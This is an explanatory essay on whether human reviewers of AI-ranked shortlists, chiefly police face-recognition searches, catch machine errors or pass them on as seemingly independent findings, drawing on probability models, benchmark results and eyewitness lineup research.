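# Does human review of AI-ranked shortlists catch errors or launder them?

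## How a ranked search and a human reviewer share a decision

Many artificial intelligence systems search a large collection and give a person a ranked list of the entries that best fit a query. The person then picks one entry or rejects them all. Police forces search photographs and fingerprints this way. Some employers rank job applicants with similar software, and some medical programs offer doctors a list of possible diagnoses.

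Organisations that run such systems tend to present the human reviewer as the safeguard. In December 2025, Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported on errors in British police face searches. The Home Office replied that "no further action would be taken without trained officers carefully reviewing results". The opposing worry is that a reviewer who mostly agrees with the machine adds little beyond formal approval, which makes a wrong answer look better supported than it was. The same reviewer could catch errors on one day and approve them on another, so it helps to see exactly where the reviewer enters the process.

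### One search from start to finish

Suppose a shop camera records a theft and nobody recognises the thief. An officer submits the clearest frame as the probe, the image that the system searches against a database. The UK's Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey, and the FBI's system held over 30 million photographs when the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, described it in *Face Recognition Technology* (2016). Some probes are never searched. Software that South Wales Police tried rejected 60% of the images officers submitted between late October 2017 and March 2018 for poor quality. Many of the rejected images were phone pictures of CCTV footage, according to Noyes and Hill's *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching*.

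The software finds the face in the picture and converts it into a row of numbers. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) tested four systems that used 512 numbers per face. Because the software was trained on millions of labelled photographs, two pictures of the same person usually produce similar rows. The software compares the probe's row with the stored row for each photograph in the database and gives each pair a similarity score, its estimate of how alike the two images are. It then ranks the photographs by score and returns the top ones as a candidate list, with the best match at rank 1.

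Two settings control what appears on that list. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory's test of the software behind the Police National Database, describes them as the number of candidates to return and the lowest score a candidate may have, called the threshold. The laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 faces but noted that lists used in practice may be shorter. The FBI's system returned between 2 and 50.

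A person then checks the candidates. Often this is a reviewer, who checks lists fairly quickly as part of other work and refers promising candidates to an examiner, a trained specialist who makes detailed comparisons. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), a benchmark run by the US standards agency NIST, lists three possible verdicts: same person, different people, or "no value", meaning that an image is too poor to support a decision. In British police work, more than one officer typically looks at the candidates, for instance the officer who ran the search and then the investigator on the case. The value of the second check depends a good deal on whether the second officer already knows the first one's conclusion. A check made without that knowledge is called a blind verification.

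Finally, the result goes to the investigator. In its best practices, the US Department of Justice advises police to use the result only as an investigative lead, never as the sole basis for an identification or for probable cause (the legal ground for an arrest), and to review the top candidates by hand before focusing on one. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Facial Recognition FRS Privacy Policy* warns in capital letters that a search result is not a positive identification. By this point, though, the detective may have only one name and never have seen the other candidates.

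### Why the list is rarely empty

The sorting step doesn't check whether the thief has a photograph in the database. Some entry always has the highest score, so, as Bhatta and colleagues point out, every probe is guaranteed a rank-one match. If the thief isn't in the database, the list consists entirely of other people, the ones whose faces score as most similar to the thief's. Grother and colleagues put the false positive rate of a system that returns a fixed number of candidates at 100%, because every search for someone outside the database returns names.

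A list is target-present if it includes the right person and target-absent if it doesn't. A list can be target-absent even when the database contains the person, because a bad photograph can push the true match too low in the ranking to be shown.

A threshold can reduce the number of candidates on the list, even to none, but it can also remove the right person. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk on the state of the technology, gives the example of eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. With no threshold, a person reviews all eight. With a threshold of 3.0, only the first remains, and the second, at 2.998, is dropped even if it is the correct match.

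The National Physical Laboratory measured this trade-off using photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. At a threshold of 0.90, searches for people outside the database returned nobody, but about 8% of searches for people in it failed to find them. At 0.70, searches for people in the database found 99.8% of them, but 32.6% of searches for people outside it returned at least one wrong candidate.

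For investigations, Grother and colleagues describe the usual threshold as effectively zero, with human review in every case. In September 2024 British police chiefs learned that their national system suggested more incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under, and they ordered a higher threshold. (In the laboratory's published results, at a threshold of 0.80, the software returned a wrong candidate in 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database, against 0.1% for white women.) The share of searches producing potential matches fell from 56% to 14%. Wilding and Boffey found that forces complained about getting fewer leads and that the chiefs reversed the order the following month. That left officers to reject more of the wrong faces themselves. The laboratory's test did not measure how well they do this.

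### What a similarity score measures

Each developer picks its own scale for match scores, so a score means something only against other scores from the same algorithm. Grother ran several algorithms on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2024 gave a score of 6803.72 and one from 2025 gave 0.4118. Both were strong matches, so the 0.4118 did not mean a 41% chance of a match. An algorithm from 2014 gave 0.562, which was a failed match despite being higher than 0.4118.

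A similarity score is easier to interpret if we know how often photographs of two different people would reach it. For both of the strong Lennon matches, that was less than once in two million comparisons. This rate is not the probability that a candidate is the wrong person. At exactly one in two million, a search through 19 million photographs of other people would be expected to return nine or ten strangers who score that high. To calculate the probability, we also need to know how likely it was, before the search, that the right person was in the database, and the similarity score carries no information about that.

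Low scores are ambiguous too. They occur when the photographs show different people, but also when they show the same person and one photograph is poor. This is why Grother and colleagues write that face recognition algorithms "are not built to do exclusion".

Scores can still be useful. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the software the Home Office has bought for its newer service. Correct matches scored between 3,981 and 18,922, while the highest-scoring wrong candidate in any search for someone not in the database scored 3,051, so any threshold between the two ranges separated them perfectly. But the photographs were generally of good quality, and the laboratory cautions that both ranges can shift with image quality, so the threshold may need adjusting for real casework.

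Bhatta and colleagues regard the score alone as an unreliable guide to whether the top candidate is the right person, so they also check where that candidate's other photographs rank, since databases often hold several of the same individual. Those photographs should also rank near the top if the candidate is the person in the probe, but much lower if a beard or the lighting produced the resemblance. In one trial with clear photographs of white women, when the candidate's other photograph ranked second, the probability that the person being searched for was in the database was about 85%. The experiment searched for every person twice, once with their photographs in the database and once without, so the probability would be lower for a police force where most of the people sought are not on file.

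### Five ways a review can end

Excluding "no value" verdicts, a review has five possible outcomes, depending on what the reviewer does and whether the right person was there to find.

| | Target-present list | Target-absent list |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer chooses the right candidate | Hit | (impossible) |
| Reviewer chooses a wrong candidate | Misidentification | False alarm |
| Reviewer rejects every candidate | Miss | Correct rejection |

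In both a misidentification and a false alarm, the reviewer picks an innocent person. The distinction matters because a reviewer who makes a misidentification could have picked the target from the list, whereas in a false alarm the target was absent and the only right answer was to choose nobody.

Any error rate calculated from these outcomes depends on the denominator. *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, which White, Towler and colleagues submitted as evidence to the UK Parliament in 2021, describes a London police trial of cameras that scan passing crowds. The Metropolitan Police divided the false matches by the number of people who walked past and reported a false positive rate of 0.1%. Researchers at the University of Essex divided them by the number of faces the software had flagged and got 80%.

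Claims about the machine's accuracy need the same care. In the test of the Police National Database software, the top candidate was the right person in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches where the database held that person's photograph, so a reviewer who always accepted rank 1 would have been wrong only three times. In the other 3,914 searches, where the database held no photograph of the person, that reviewer would have raised a false alarm every time, unless a threshold had already emptied the list. With good photographs and recent software, a reviewer can therefore improve little on lists that contain the right person, and can help mostly by rejecting lists that don't.

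### Three questions that tests can answer

Whether human review catches errors or passes them on is too loose a question to measure, but it breaks down into narrower ones.

To test whether human review helps, a person using the ranked list should be compared with both the machine alone and a person alone. The machine needs a sensible threshold, because without one it can never reject anybody. A person can't search 19 million photographs alone, so the fair comparison is with someone who judges the same faces without seeing the machine's ranks or scores. White and colleagues complain that tests of the whole system, software and people together, are rare. Benchmarks usually stop at the candidate list, but Noyes and Hill point out that human accuracy limits the accuracy of the result when a person makes the final decision. That limit may be low. In one study that White and colleagues cite, working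 staff got half of their decisions on lists of eight faces wrong.

Judging whether human review catches errors requires knowing how often the reviewer accepts the machine's answer when it is wrong. Overall accuracy can hide this, because a reviewer who agrees with a good machine will usually be right. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight, or to look less carefully because of it. It could come from a displayed score or from a candidate's place at the top of the list. To detect it, an experimenter has to supply wrong answers deliberately and count how many the reviewers accept. The experimenter also needs to know how people judge the same images without the machine's answer, since some pairs of faces would fool almost anyone.

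Later decision-makers may treat the human choice as separate evidence. If a reviewer picks the top candidate largely because the computer ranked it first, and the case file then records that a trained officer identified the suspect, a detective reading the file may count two findings when there was really only one. Here, "laundering" means passing on a machine's error so that it looks like an independent human finding, whether or not anyone intends it. Lawyers have called a version involving eyewitnesses "witness-washing". White and colleagues warn that an error early in an investigation can bias how people interpret later evidence. They add that this problem is worse in police searches because the people in the database may have previous convictions or live near the scene, so a wrong candidate can easily look like a plausible suspect.

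A review process can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A reviewer who rejects nine out of ten wrong candidates makes the system much safer, but the tenth still goes forward with the reviewer's endorsement.

Answering any of them requires knowing the truth independently of the reviewer, which is seldom possible in ordinary casework. South Wales Police found a possible true match on the list for 73% of the probes its software accepted, but, as Noyes and Hill note, a police operator decided what counted as a true match, and operators make mistakes. At Police Scotland, 2% of searches return a potential match, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. Neither percentage shows how many of the matches were right.

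Much of the evidence comes from studies of faces, fingerprints and eyewitness lineups because researchers can avoid this problem there. They know who sat for each photograph and whose finger left each print, and they can leave the right answer off a list. A lineup can include fillers, people known to be innocent, so a witness who chooses one is certainly wrong. Job shortlists are harder to score because an employer rarely finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

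## What probability theory predicts about reviewing a ranked list

A few inputs are enough to calculate what review could achieve in theory: how often the machine is right, how often the reviewer changes its answers for better or worse, and how often the right person is in the database. Nobody knows most of these for real police work, so the worked examples use invented numbers.

### When a reviewer makes a good machine worse

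Review can correct one of the machine's wrong answers or spoil one of its right ones. The fix rate is the share of wrong answers that review corrects, and the break rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. Writing P for probability, the effect on accuracy is:

net effect = P(machine wrong) × fix rate − P(machine right) × break rate

Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer fixes 30% of its errors but makes 5% of its right answers wrong. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 30 of the machine's 100 errors and makes 45 of its 900 right answers wrong. Review therefore lowers accuracy from 90% to 88.5%, even though the reviewer fixes errors at six times the rate of making right answers wrong.

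A reviewer breaks even when the ratio of their fix rate (the share of wrong answers they correct) to their break rate (the share of right answers they spoil) equals the machine's ratio of right answers to wrong ones. That ratio is 9 for a machine that is right 90% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. With the 99% machine, a reviewer who corrects half of all errors still does more harm than good if they spoil more than about one right answer in 200.

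Human review has more room to improve results when the AI is less accurate. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) made a similar count for teams of people and AI systems answering questions, except that the people guessed first and then decided whether to switch to an AI's answer. Good switches outnumbered bad ones. The teams got 81.7% of answers right, while picking the best AI system for each question would have got about 75%. At 75% accuracy, the break-even ratio is only 3.

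In database searches, the machine's accuracy depends on whether the person being searched for is on file. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Police National Database software, the top candidate was wrong in only three of the searches for people on file. To break even on searches of that kind, a reviewer's fix rate would have to be 1,170 times the break rate. Without a threshold, every top candidate was wrong in the searches for people not on file, and including those searches lowers the break-even ratio to about 0.9.

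The formula also wrongly treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose that every fix prevents a false accusation, every break loses a genuine lead, and a false accusation is ten times as bad as a lost lead (also an invented figure). The break-even ratio for the 90% machine then falls from 9 to 0.9, and the reviewer who lowered accuracy by 1.5 points is well worth having.

This prediction also assumes that the fix rate stays the same as the machine improves. That rate may well fall, because the remaining errors are likely to involve faces that fool people too.

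### Why larger databases hold closer look-alikes

A search returns the highest-scoring faces it finds, so the wrong faces a reviewer sees score higher than typical wrong faces. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) compared the similarity scores of ordinary pairs of different people with the score of the best wrong match in each search. The best wrong matches typically scored higher, as expected, because each was the maximum from its search.

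How much higher depends on the size of the database. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of wrong people follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The highest score among 1,000 wrong people is then, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Among a million it is about 4.9, and among 19 million about 5.4. In this range, each tenfold increase adds roughly half a standard deviation.

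The right person's score doesn't rise with the size of the database. Suppose it averages 5 standard deviations above the strangers' mean and has a standard deviation of 1 on the same scale, as it might for a poor probe. At least one stranger would then outrank the right person about 5% of the time in a database of 1,000 people and about 45% of the time in a database of a million.

The simulations in *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2022) behaved in much this way. With ten artificial features per person, the right person came first in about 58% of searches of 1,000 people and in fewer than 15% of searches of 64,000. The error rates for single pairs hardly changed, but searching more people gave the software many more chances to go wrong. Adding features restored the accuracy, which fits the National Physical Laboratory's near-perfect results with good photographs and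 about 180,000 images, so the danger is greatest when the probe carries little information.

Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, measured how this effect changes human choices. They searched for Black men in databases of police booking photographs, after removing all photographs of the man being searched for, and kept the top-ranked candidate, who was therefore always the wrong person. The candidate's average similarity to the man rose from 0.181 with 500 photographs to 0.249 with 5,000 and 0.406 with about 24,000, on a scale where identical images score 1. Students who had just learned to recognise the man then looked for him in a six-photo lineup that contained the candidate instead. They chose the candidate 8.2%, 8.7% and 20.2% of the time for the three database sizes, respectively.

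The bell-curve model predicts a gentler rise than that final jump. The largest database came from a later release of the photo collection, and the experiment used at most eight men per database, so database size may not explain the whole jump.

Close look-alikes are not especially rare, even in modest collections. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) examined 15,455 unrelated people and found that 39.8% resembled someone else in the collection at least as closely as the average pair of identical twins resemble each other, as measured by one similarity program. At a stricter threshold, the share fell to about 1.5%.

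Fingerprint databases face the same trade-off. Busey, Silapiruti and Vanderkolk (2014), in *The relation between sensitivity, similar non-matches and database size*, simulated databases of increasing size. As prints were added, the chance that the database held the person sought rose and then levelled off, while the number of close non-matches kept growing. Their measure of how well a search separates that person from the close non-matches therefore rose at first and then fell, which suggests that a database has a best size. The best size in practice would depend on how good the matching is and on who gets added, because records of people likely to leave prints at crime scenes are more useful than other records.

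A threshold that stays fixed doesn't remove the problem, because every new photograph is another chance for a stranger to clear it. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the standard formula. If f is the chance that one comparison wrongly clears the threshold and N is the number of people in the database, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − f)^N

If f were, say, one in a million, the formula would give 9.5% for a database of 100,000 people and 63% for a million. The result also depends on who is in the database, because f is usually higher between people of the same sex, age group and origin. The formula doesn't apply to some software, which adjusts its scores to keep the false positive rate constant as the database grows. An operator can also reduce false positives by raising the threshold, but the search will then miss more of the right people.

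Both the bell-curve calculation and NIST's formula assume that a probe's scores against different strangers are independent, but a blurred probe can shift all of them together. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* describes an earlier theoretical model that made the same assumption and fitted real results poorly, then did much better once it accounted for image quality. Tulyakov and Govindaraju (2012) also found that predictions from small databases go wrong partly because they pool scores from different searches.

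The exact figures are uncertain, but the direction of the effect is not, because adding people to a database can never make its closest look-alike less similar to the probe.

### When the right person is not on the list

This example uses 1,000 imaginary searches and invented rates. When the target is in the database, the software lists them 90% of the time. If the list includes the target, the reviewer chooses the target 60% of the time and a wrong candidate 15% of the time. If the list doesn't include the target, the reviewer still chooses someone 40% of the time. The table compares the results when the target is in the database for 50% of searches and for only 10%.

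| Illustrative results of 1,000 searches | Target in database 50% of the time | Target in database 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Target-present lists | 450 | 90 |
| Target-absent lists | 550 | 910 |
| Hits | 270 | 54 |
| Misidentifications | 67.5 | 13.5 |
| False alarms | 220 | 364 |
| Total people named | 557.5 | 431.5 |
| Share of people named who are the right one | about 48% | about 12.5% |

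The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns. What changes is the number of lists on which every possible choice is wrong.

The same example shows how review can greatly raise accuracy and still leave most of the named people innocent. Suppose the target is always at rank 1 when listed. Without review, a force that accepted every top candidate would be right in 45% of searches in the first column and 9% in the second. With review, 60% of decisions are right in both columns, counting correct rejections, which is a gain of 51 points in the second. Yet seven out of every eight people the reviewer names in the second column are still the wrong person, because the gain comes from lists on which the reviewer correctly names nobody.

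Reducing false alarms would help more than increasing hits. In the second column, cutting the false alarm rate from 40% to 10% would raise the share of named people who are right from 12.5% to about 34%. Raising the hit rate from 60% to 80% would raise it only to 16%.

These calculations assume that the reviewer's rates stay the same when targets become rarer. A reviewer who learns that most lists are empty might require a closer resemblance before choosing anyone, which signal-detection models of eyewitness lineups represent as a stricter decision criterion. That would reduce both false alarms and hits. But police reviewers seldom get the feedback they would need to adjust this way, because they rarely learn for certain who was in the probe.

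Software might supply some of the missing information. Bhatta and colleagues found that their check on where a candidate's other photographs rank was similarly accurate across demographic groups, though it worked only with newer face matchers. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) describes another method, which runs several matchers and treats agreement on the top candidate as a sign that the person is in the database. In one test with ten matchers and clear probes, this rule correctly classified 99.9% of the searches in which the person was in the database and 94.3% of those in which the person wasn't. With the most degraded probes, where a police reviewer would most want the help, it correctly classified only 27.7% of the searches in which the person was in the database.

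### From one comparison to a whole list

Examiner error rates often describe a single comparison, but reviewing a list requires many. If an examiner has a hypothetical 0.2% chance of wrongly matching any one pair, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among 20 wrong candidates is 1 − 0.998^20, or about 3.9%. For 200 wrong candidates, it is about 33%.

Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024), in *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates*, apply this reasoning to tool marks. They pooled three studies of scratch marks and got an error rate of 2% for one comparison. At that rate, the chance of at least one error is 18.3% over 10 comparisons and 86.7% over 100. They calculate that the error rate per comparison can't exceed one in 10,000 if a search of 1,000 entries is to have at most a 10% chance of a false discovery.

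The number of comparisons an examiner has made isn't always obvious. To match a cut wire to a cutting tool, an examiner slides the wire along a test cut until the scratches line up. For one ordinary tool, Vanderplas and colleagues count at least 15 separate positions. A computer moving the wire one pixel at a time would make about 40,000 comparisons, but neighbouring positions share most of their scratches, so these don't count as 40,000 independent tests in the formula. For database searches, Vanderplas and colleagues want examiners to report how many entries the system searched, how many it returned and how many a person then compared.

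Candidates on a list aren't independent either, since all of them resemble the same probe. If each of the 20 comparisons carries a 0.2% risk of error, the chance of at least one error is between 0.2%, if the errors always occur together, and 4%, if they never do. Assuming independence gives 3.9%, so dependence between candidates could raise the risk only slightly above that figure.

A much bigger problem is the assumption that every comparison carries the same risk. Studies that pair prints at random are a poor guide to a list that software has filled with the closest prints it could find. *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* (Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues, 2022) cites a test in which examiners wrongly matched two close non-matches 15.9% and 28.1% of the time. If one candidate on the imaginary list is a look-alike with a 15.9% risk and the other 19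 stay at 0.2%, the chance of a false match rises from 3.9% to about 19%.

Longer lists can still be worth reviewing if the right person often ranks low. With a clear probe and modern software, that seldom happens, so the later candidates mostly add chances for error.

### Counting the same resemblance twice

An investigator has to decide how much weight to give a reviewer's agreement with the machine. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. The probability of disease is 6.5% after one flag and 83.1% after two independent flags. But if the doctor simply repeats the AI's verdict, the probability stays at 6.5% after the second flag.

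How much a reviewer's approval tells us depends on how much more often the reviewer approves right answers than wrong ones. If every unfixed error counts as an approval, the imaginary reviewer who wrongly changes 5% of right answers and fixes 30% of wrong ones approves 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Approval therefore multiplies the odds that the machine is right by 95/70, or about 1.36. If the machine is right 90% of the time before review, its approved answers are right 92.4% of the time.

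Suppose a detective believes that the reviewer worked independently and would approve a wrong face only 1% of the time, perhaps because that was the reviewer's error rate on randomly paired faces. The detective would multiply the odds by 95 instead of 1.36 and conclude that the match is 99.9% certain. In this invented case, laundering is the difference between the share of approved matches that are wrong, about one in 13, and the detective's estimate of that share, about one in 850.

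Amin and colleagues measure the dependence as the share of the machine's information that the person already has. If a reviewer and the machine each rely on ten details of a face, and eight are the same, the overlap is 80%. Between them they have twelve details, but someone who treats their conclusions as independent counts twenty, a mistake called correlation neglect.

In the model, double counting can make an informative machine harmful. When overlap is low, even a weak machine helps a person. At intermediate overlap, a weak machine makes the person's decisions worse, and only a stronger one helps. At high overlap, combining the two is never the best option, and the person should decide alone until the machine is good enough to decide alone. The model assumes that people know exactly how reliable each source is and are wrong only about the overlap. Someone who also distrusted the machine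 might accidentally cancel out part of the double counting.

Face search probably has high overlap, since the reviewer and the software judge the same two photographs, but the overlap isn't total. The students in the lineup experiment by Argueta and colleagues often relied on hairstyle, while the software was built to emphasise more stable features. Even so, different methods can produce the same mistakes. In the tests of agreement between matchers, two programs given a clear photograph of someone outside the database put the same stranger first about 35% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, they would rarely have chosen the same person from the thousands in the database.

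Within a single fingerprint comparison, too, multiplying the frequencies of features as if they were independent can make a print look rarer than it is. Thompson, Black and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Fingerprint Examination*, point out that ridge endings are more common on thumbs and index fingers than on the other fingers, and that a feature's position is related to its direction. They add that fingerprint search systems aren't designed to measure how strongly a candidate's resemblance supports a match.

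A suspect's resemblance to the thief is weaker evidence when it was used to find him. If detectives suspect a man because of a witness's tip and then find that he looks like the thief on camera, the resemblance is new evidence. But a man found by searching millions of faces for that resemblance would look like the thief whether or not he was guilty, so a reviewer who confirms the likeness confirms only that the search worked as intended. Independent support has to come from something other than the photograph, such as stolen goods in the man's possession or records placing him at the shop.

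## What eyewitness lineup experiments show about choosing from a set

A second look at the photograph cannot offer independent support, but an eyewitness might seem to. Police in many countries test a witness's memory with a lineup, which usually shows one suspect among at least five fillers, people known to be innocent. The witness can pick someone or say that the culprit isn't there. Psychologists have spent decades measuring the mistakes people make in this task. A reviewer with a candidate list faces much the same choice, since at most one of several similar faces is right.

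### How fillers expose guessing

A witness who remembers nothing and picks someone anyway will choose the suspect in a six-person lineup only one time in six, if the suspect doesn't stand out. The other five times, the witness picks a filler and the police know it is a mistake. Steblay and Wells (2020) point out in *Assessment of bias in police lineups* that this works even in real cases, where nobody knows for certain whether the suspect is guilty.

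Witnesses often choose someone the police know to be innocent. A summary of a 2020 review by Wells, Kovera and colleagues, *Recommendations for eyewitness identification evidence* (2020), reports that this happened in 23.7% of 6,734 real lineups and 27.9% of the time in laboratory studies. Witnesses choose the suspect in about 40% of real lineups, so more than a third of those who choose anybody make this mistake. Some of these errors go unrecorded. In a 2013 survey that Steblay and Wells cite, 37% of US police agencies admitted that they wrote no report when a witness didn't pick the suspect.

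Filler choices can show when witnesses are guessing. In *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, Wixted and Mickes (2025) reanalysed the choices of 348 robbery witnesses in Houston. Witnesses with low confidence chose a filler 54 times and the suspect 15 times. That ratio of 3.6 to 1 is not far from the 5 to 1 that pure guessing would produce. Witnesses with high confidence chose a filler 17 times and the suspect 71 times.

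Wixted and Mickes fitted a statistical model to the same Houston counts and estimated that the suspect was innocent in 65% of the lineups. They checked the method on a laboratory experiment with 6,230 people, after pooling the lineups with and without the culprit, as they are in police records. They estimated that the culprit was in 45% of one set of lineups and 60% of another, when the true figures were 50% and 61%.

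This estimate depends on the lineups being fair, meaning that witnesses choose an innocent suspect no more often than a filler. To test fairness, researchers give the witness's description to people who never saw the crime and ask them to pick out the suspect. In a fair lineup of six, they pick the suspect a sixth of the time. Across 1,548 real lineups from five field studies, Steblay and Wells found that between 33% and 68% were biased towards the suspect, depending on the jurisdiction. Wixted and Mickes reply that the Houston lineups passed this test, and that they found no bias when they used a version of their model that allowed for it.

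### Choosing the closest face

One explanation for wrong choices is relative judgement, a central theme of *Recommendations for Lineups and Photospreads* (Wells, Small and colleagues, 1998). A witness who judges relatively picks whoever in the lineup looks most like the culprit, while one who judges absolutely compares each face with memory and picks one only if it matches well enough. Relative judgement works when the culprit is in the lineup, but when he isn't, somebody still looks most like him, just as a database search always has a top-ranked candidate.

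The usual advice is to warn witnesses that the culprit may be absent. Critics of the early reforms argue that such measures only make witnesses more cautious, which would reduce correct choices as well as wrong ones. In *Unfair lineups make witnesses more likely to confuse innocent and guilty suspects*, Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016) gave every participant this warning and a "Not Present" button, but between 53% and 55% still chose someone from fair lineups that didn't include the culprit.

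Another remedy was the sequential lineup, which shows the photographs one at a time so that witnesses can't compare them side by side. An article from the US Office of Justice Programs reported that in laboratory tests where the officer in charge didn't know who the suspect was, identifications from sequential lineups were twice as reliable as those from traditional ones. Many police forces adopted the method, and in a national survey from the National Institute of Justice, 61% of US agencies showed photographs one at a time and 24% all at once.

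According to the same survey report, newer studies find no clear advantage for sequential lineups and sometimes a modest one for simultaneous lineups, which show everyone together. Much of the dispute is about what counts as an improvement. A procedure can reduce mistaken choices by making witnesses less willing to choose, without making them better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. Researchers measure that ability with d′, the distance between the average memory signals from guilty and innocent suspects, in standard deviations. Wixted and Mickes estimated d′ at 2.93 for Houston's simultaneous lineups and 2.03 for its sequential ones. In the laboratory experiment, it was 1.96 for simultaneous lineups and 1.69 for sequential ones.

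Sequential lineups, which show witnesses one photograph at a time, may still help when the suspect stands out. Steblay and Wells examined 190 real lineups from four cities and found that witnesses picked the suspect from biased lineups almost twice as often when they saw all the photographs together.

### What happens when one face stands out

Colloff, Wade and Strange tested 8,925 people to see how a suspect who stands out affects the choices witnesses make in a lineup. Each person watched one of four short videos of a crime committed by a man with a distinctive facial feature, and about eight minutes later saw a lineup of six photographs. In the fair lineups, the researchers either gave everyone a similar feature or hid that part of every face with a blur or a black block. In the unfair lineups, only the suspect had the feature. When the culprit was absent, an innocent man with a similar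 feature took his place.

| What people did | Three kinds of fair lineup | Unfair lineup |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit present: chose the culprit | 28–31% | 57% |
| Culprit present: chose a filler | 34–36% | 19% |
| Culprit present: chose nobody | 35–37% | 25% |
| Culprit absent: chose the innocent suspect | about 9% | 36% |
| Culprit absent: chose a filler | 44–46% | 22% |
| Culprit absent: chose nobody | 45–47% | 43% |

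When the culprit was absent, people rejected the unfair lineup almost as often as the fair ones, but those who chose someone picked the innocent suspect more often and fillers less often. The unfair lineup roughly doubled correct identifications of the culprit but roughly quadrupled choices of the innocent suspect. If half of all suspects were guilty, a chosen suspect would be guilty about 76% of the time with the fair lineups and 61% with the unfair one. People who saw the unfair lineup were less accurate at every level of confidence.

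The 9% is an estimate. The fair lineups had no designated innocent suspect, so the researchers divided all the wrong choices by six, which assumes that witnesses are no more likely to choose an innocent suspect than any other lineup member.

A leading explanation is that witnesses who see the same bruise on every face realise it can't help them and turn to other features. When only the suspect has it, they rely on it, even though an innocent suspect might have one too. In *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?*, Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the eye movements of 100 students. In some lineups, the researchers had edited the target's eyes, nose or mouth onto every face. The students were more accurate with these lineups, but they didn't look at the shared feature any less, and how long they looked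 at it didn't predict whether they were right. If people discount shared features, they may not do it by looking elsewhere. The experiment couldn't show what happens to an innocent suspect, because the target was in every lineup and the students had to choose someone.

### Why fillers can resemble a suspect too closely

About a third of US police departments try to choose fillers who look as similar to the suspect as possible, but close copies protect guilty suspects as well as innocent ones. Colloff, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing the selection of fillers in police lineups*, argue for fillers who match the witness's description but otherwise look unlike the suspect.

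Their reasoning uses a simple model from signal detection theory, which treats recognition as picking out a signal from random noise. Suppose that a face has 20 features, each with five possible settings, and that the witness remembers all 20 of the culprit's but mentions only five to the police. Everyone in the lineup matches those five. An innocent person also matches about three of the other 15 by chance, making eight in all, while the culprit matches all 20. Each feature adds noise with a variance of 1, so the standard deviation of the total is √20, and the gap between the culprit and a filler is:

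d′ = (20 − 8) / √20 ≈ 2.68

The witness considers the face with the strongest signal and picks it if the signal is strong enough.

Now suppose the police choose fillers who fit the description but look unlike the suspect in other ways. If the suspect is guilty, these fillers match the culprit on fewer than eight features, so the culprit stands out more. If the suspect is innocent, looking unlike him makes a filler no more or less likely to look like the culprit, so the fillers and the innocent suspect all still match the culprit on about eight features.

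The first experiment supported this prediction. 10,559 people watched a video of a man stealing a laptop and then saw a six-person lineup. The researchers had sorted 327 men who fitted the thief's description into three groups by their similarity to the suspect. Using the least similar group raised the hit rate by about 10% and left the innocent suspect's risk of being picked largely unchanged.

A second experiment, with 9,173 people, sorted the fillers by their similarity to the culprit, even in lineups where the suspect was innocent. Dissimilar fillers now made the innocent suspect stand out too. People chose both guilty and innocent suspects more often and were worse at telling them apart. Police can't normally select fillers this way because, if the suspect is innocent, they don't know what the culprit looks like, although a camera image can give them some idea.

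### When everyone on the list is a suspect

Every face on a candidate list might be the culprit, so a reviewer who guesses can't pick a filler, someone known to be innocent. Whichever face the reviewer picks becomes a lead, and nothing about the choice shows that it was a guess. A lineup with fillers, by contrast, is "a test that can be failed", according to *Face Matching Lineups* (Yuen, 2024), a master's thesis on identification from video. The psychologists Wixted and Wells list having only one suspect per lineup among the conditions for trusting a confident witness, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness confidence can predict accuracy of identifications, researchers find*.

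A candidate who was in prison on the day of the theft could serve as an accidental filler. If the reviewer picked that candidate, the error would come to light only if somebody checked, and learning about the reviewer's accuracy would also require keeping count of such cases.

Adding faces therefore has different effects on lineups and candidate lists. *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database* reports a test with lineups of 6, 9 and 12 faces. The estimated risk to an innocent suspect was 4.9%, 4.3% and 3.4%, a decline that could be due to chance. Each estimate is the total rate of wrong choices divided by the number of faces, so the total rates were about 29%, 39% and 41%. In a lineup, nearly all of those wrong choices fall on people whom nobody will arrest, but on a candidate list they would all fall on possible suspects.

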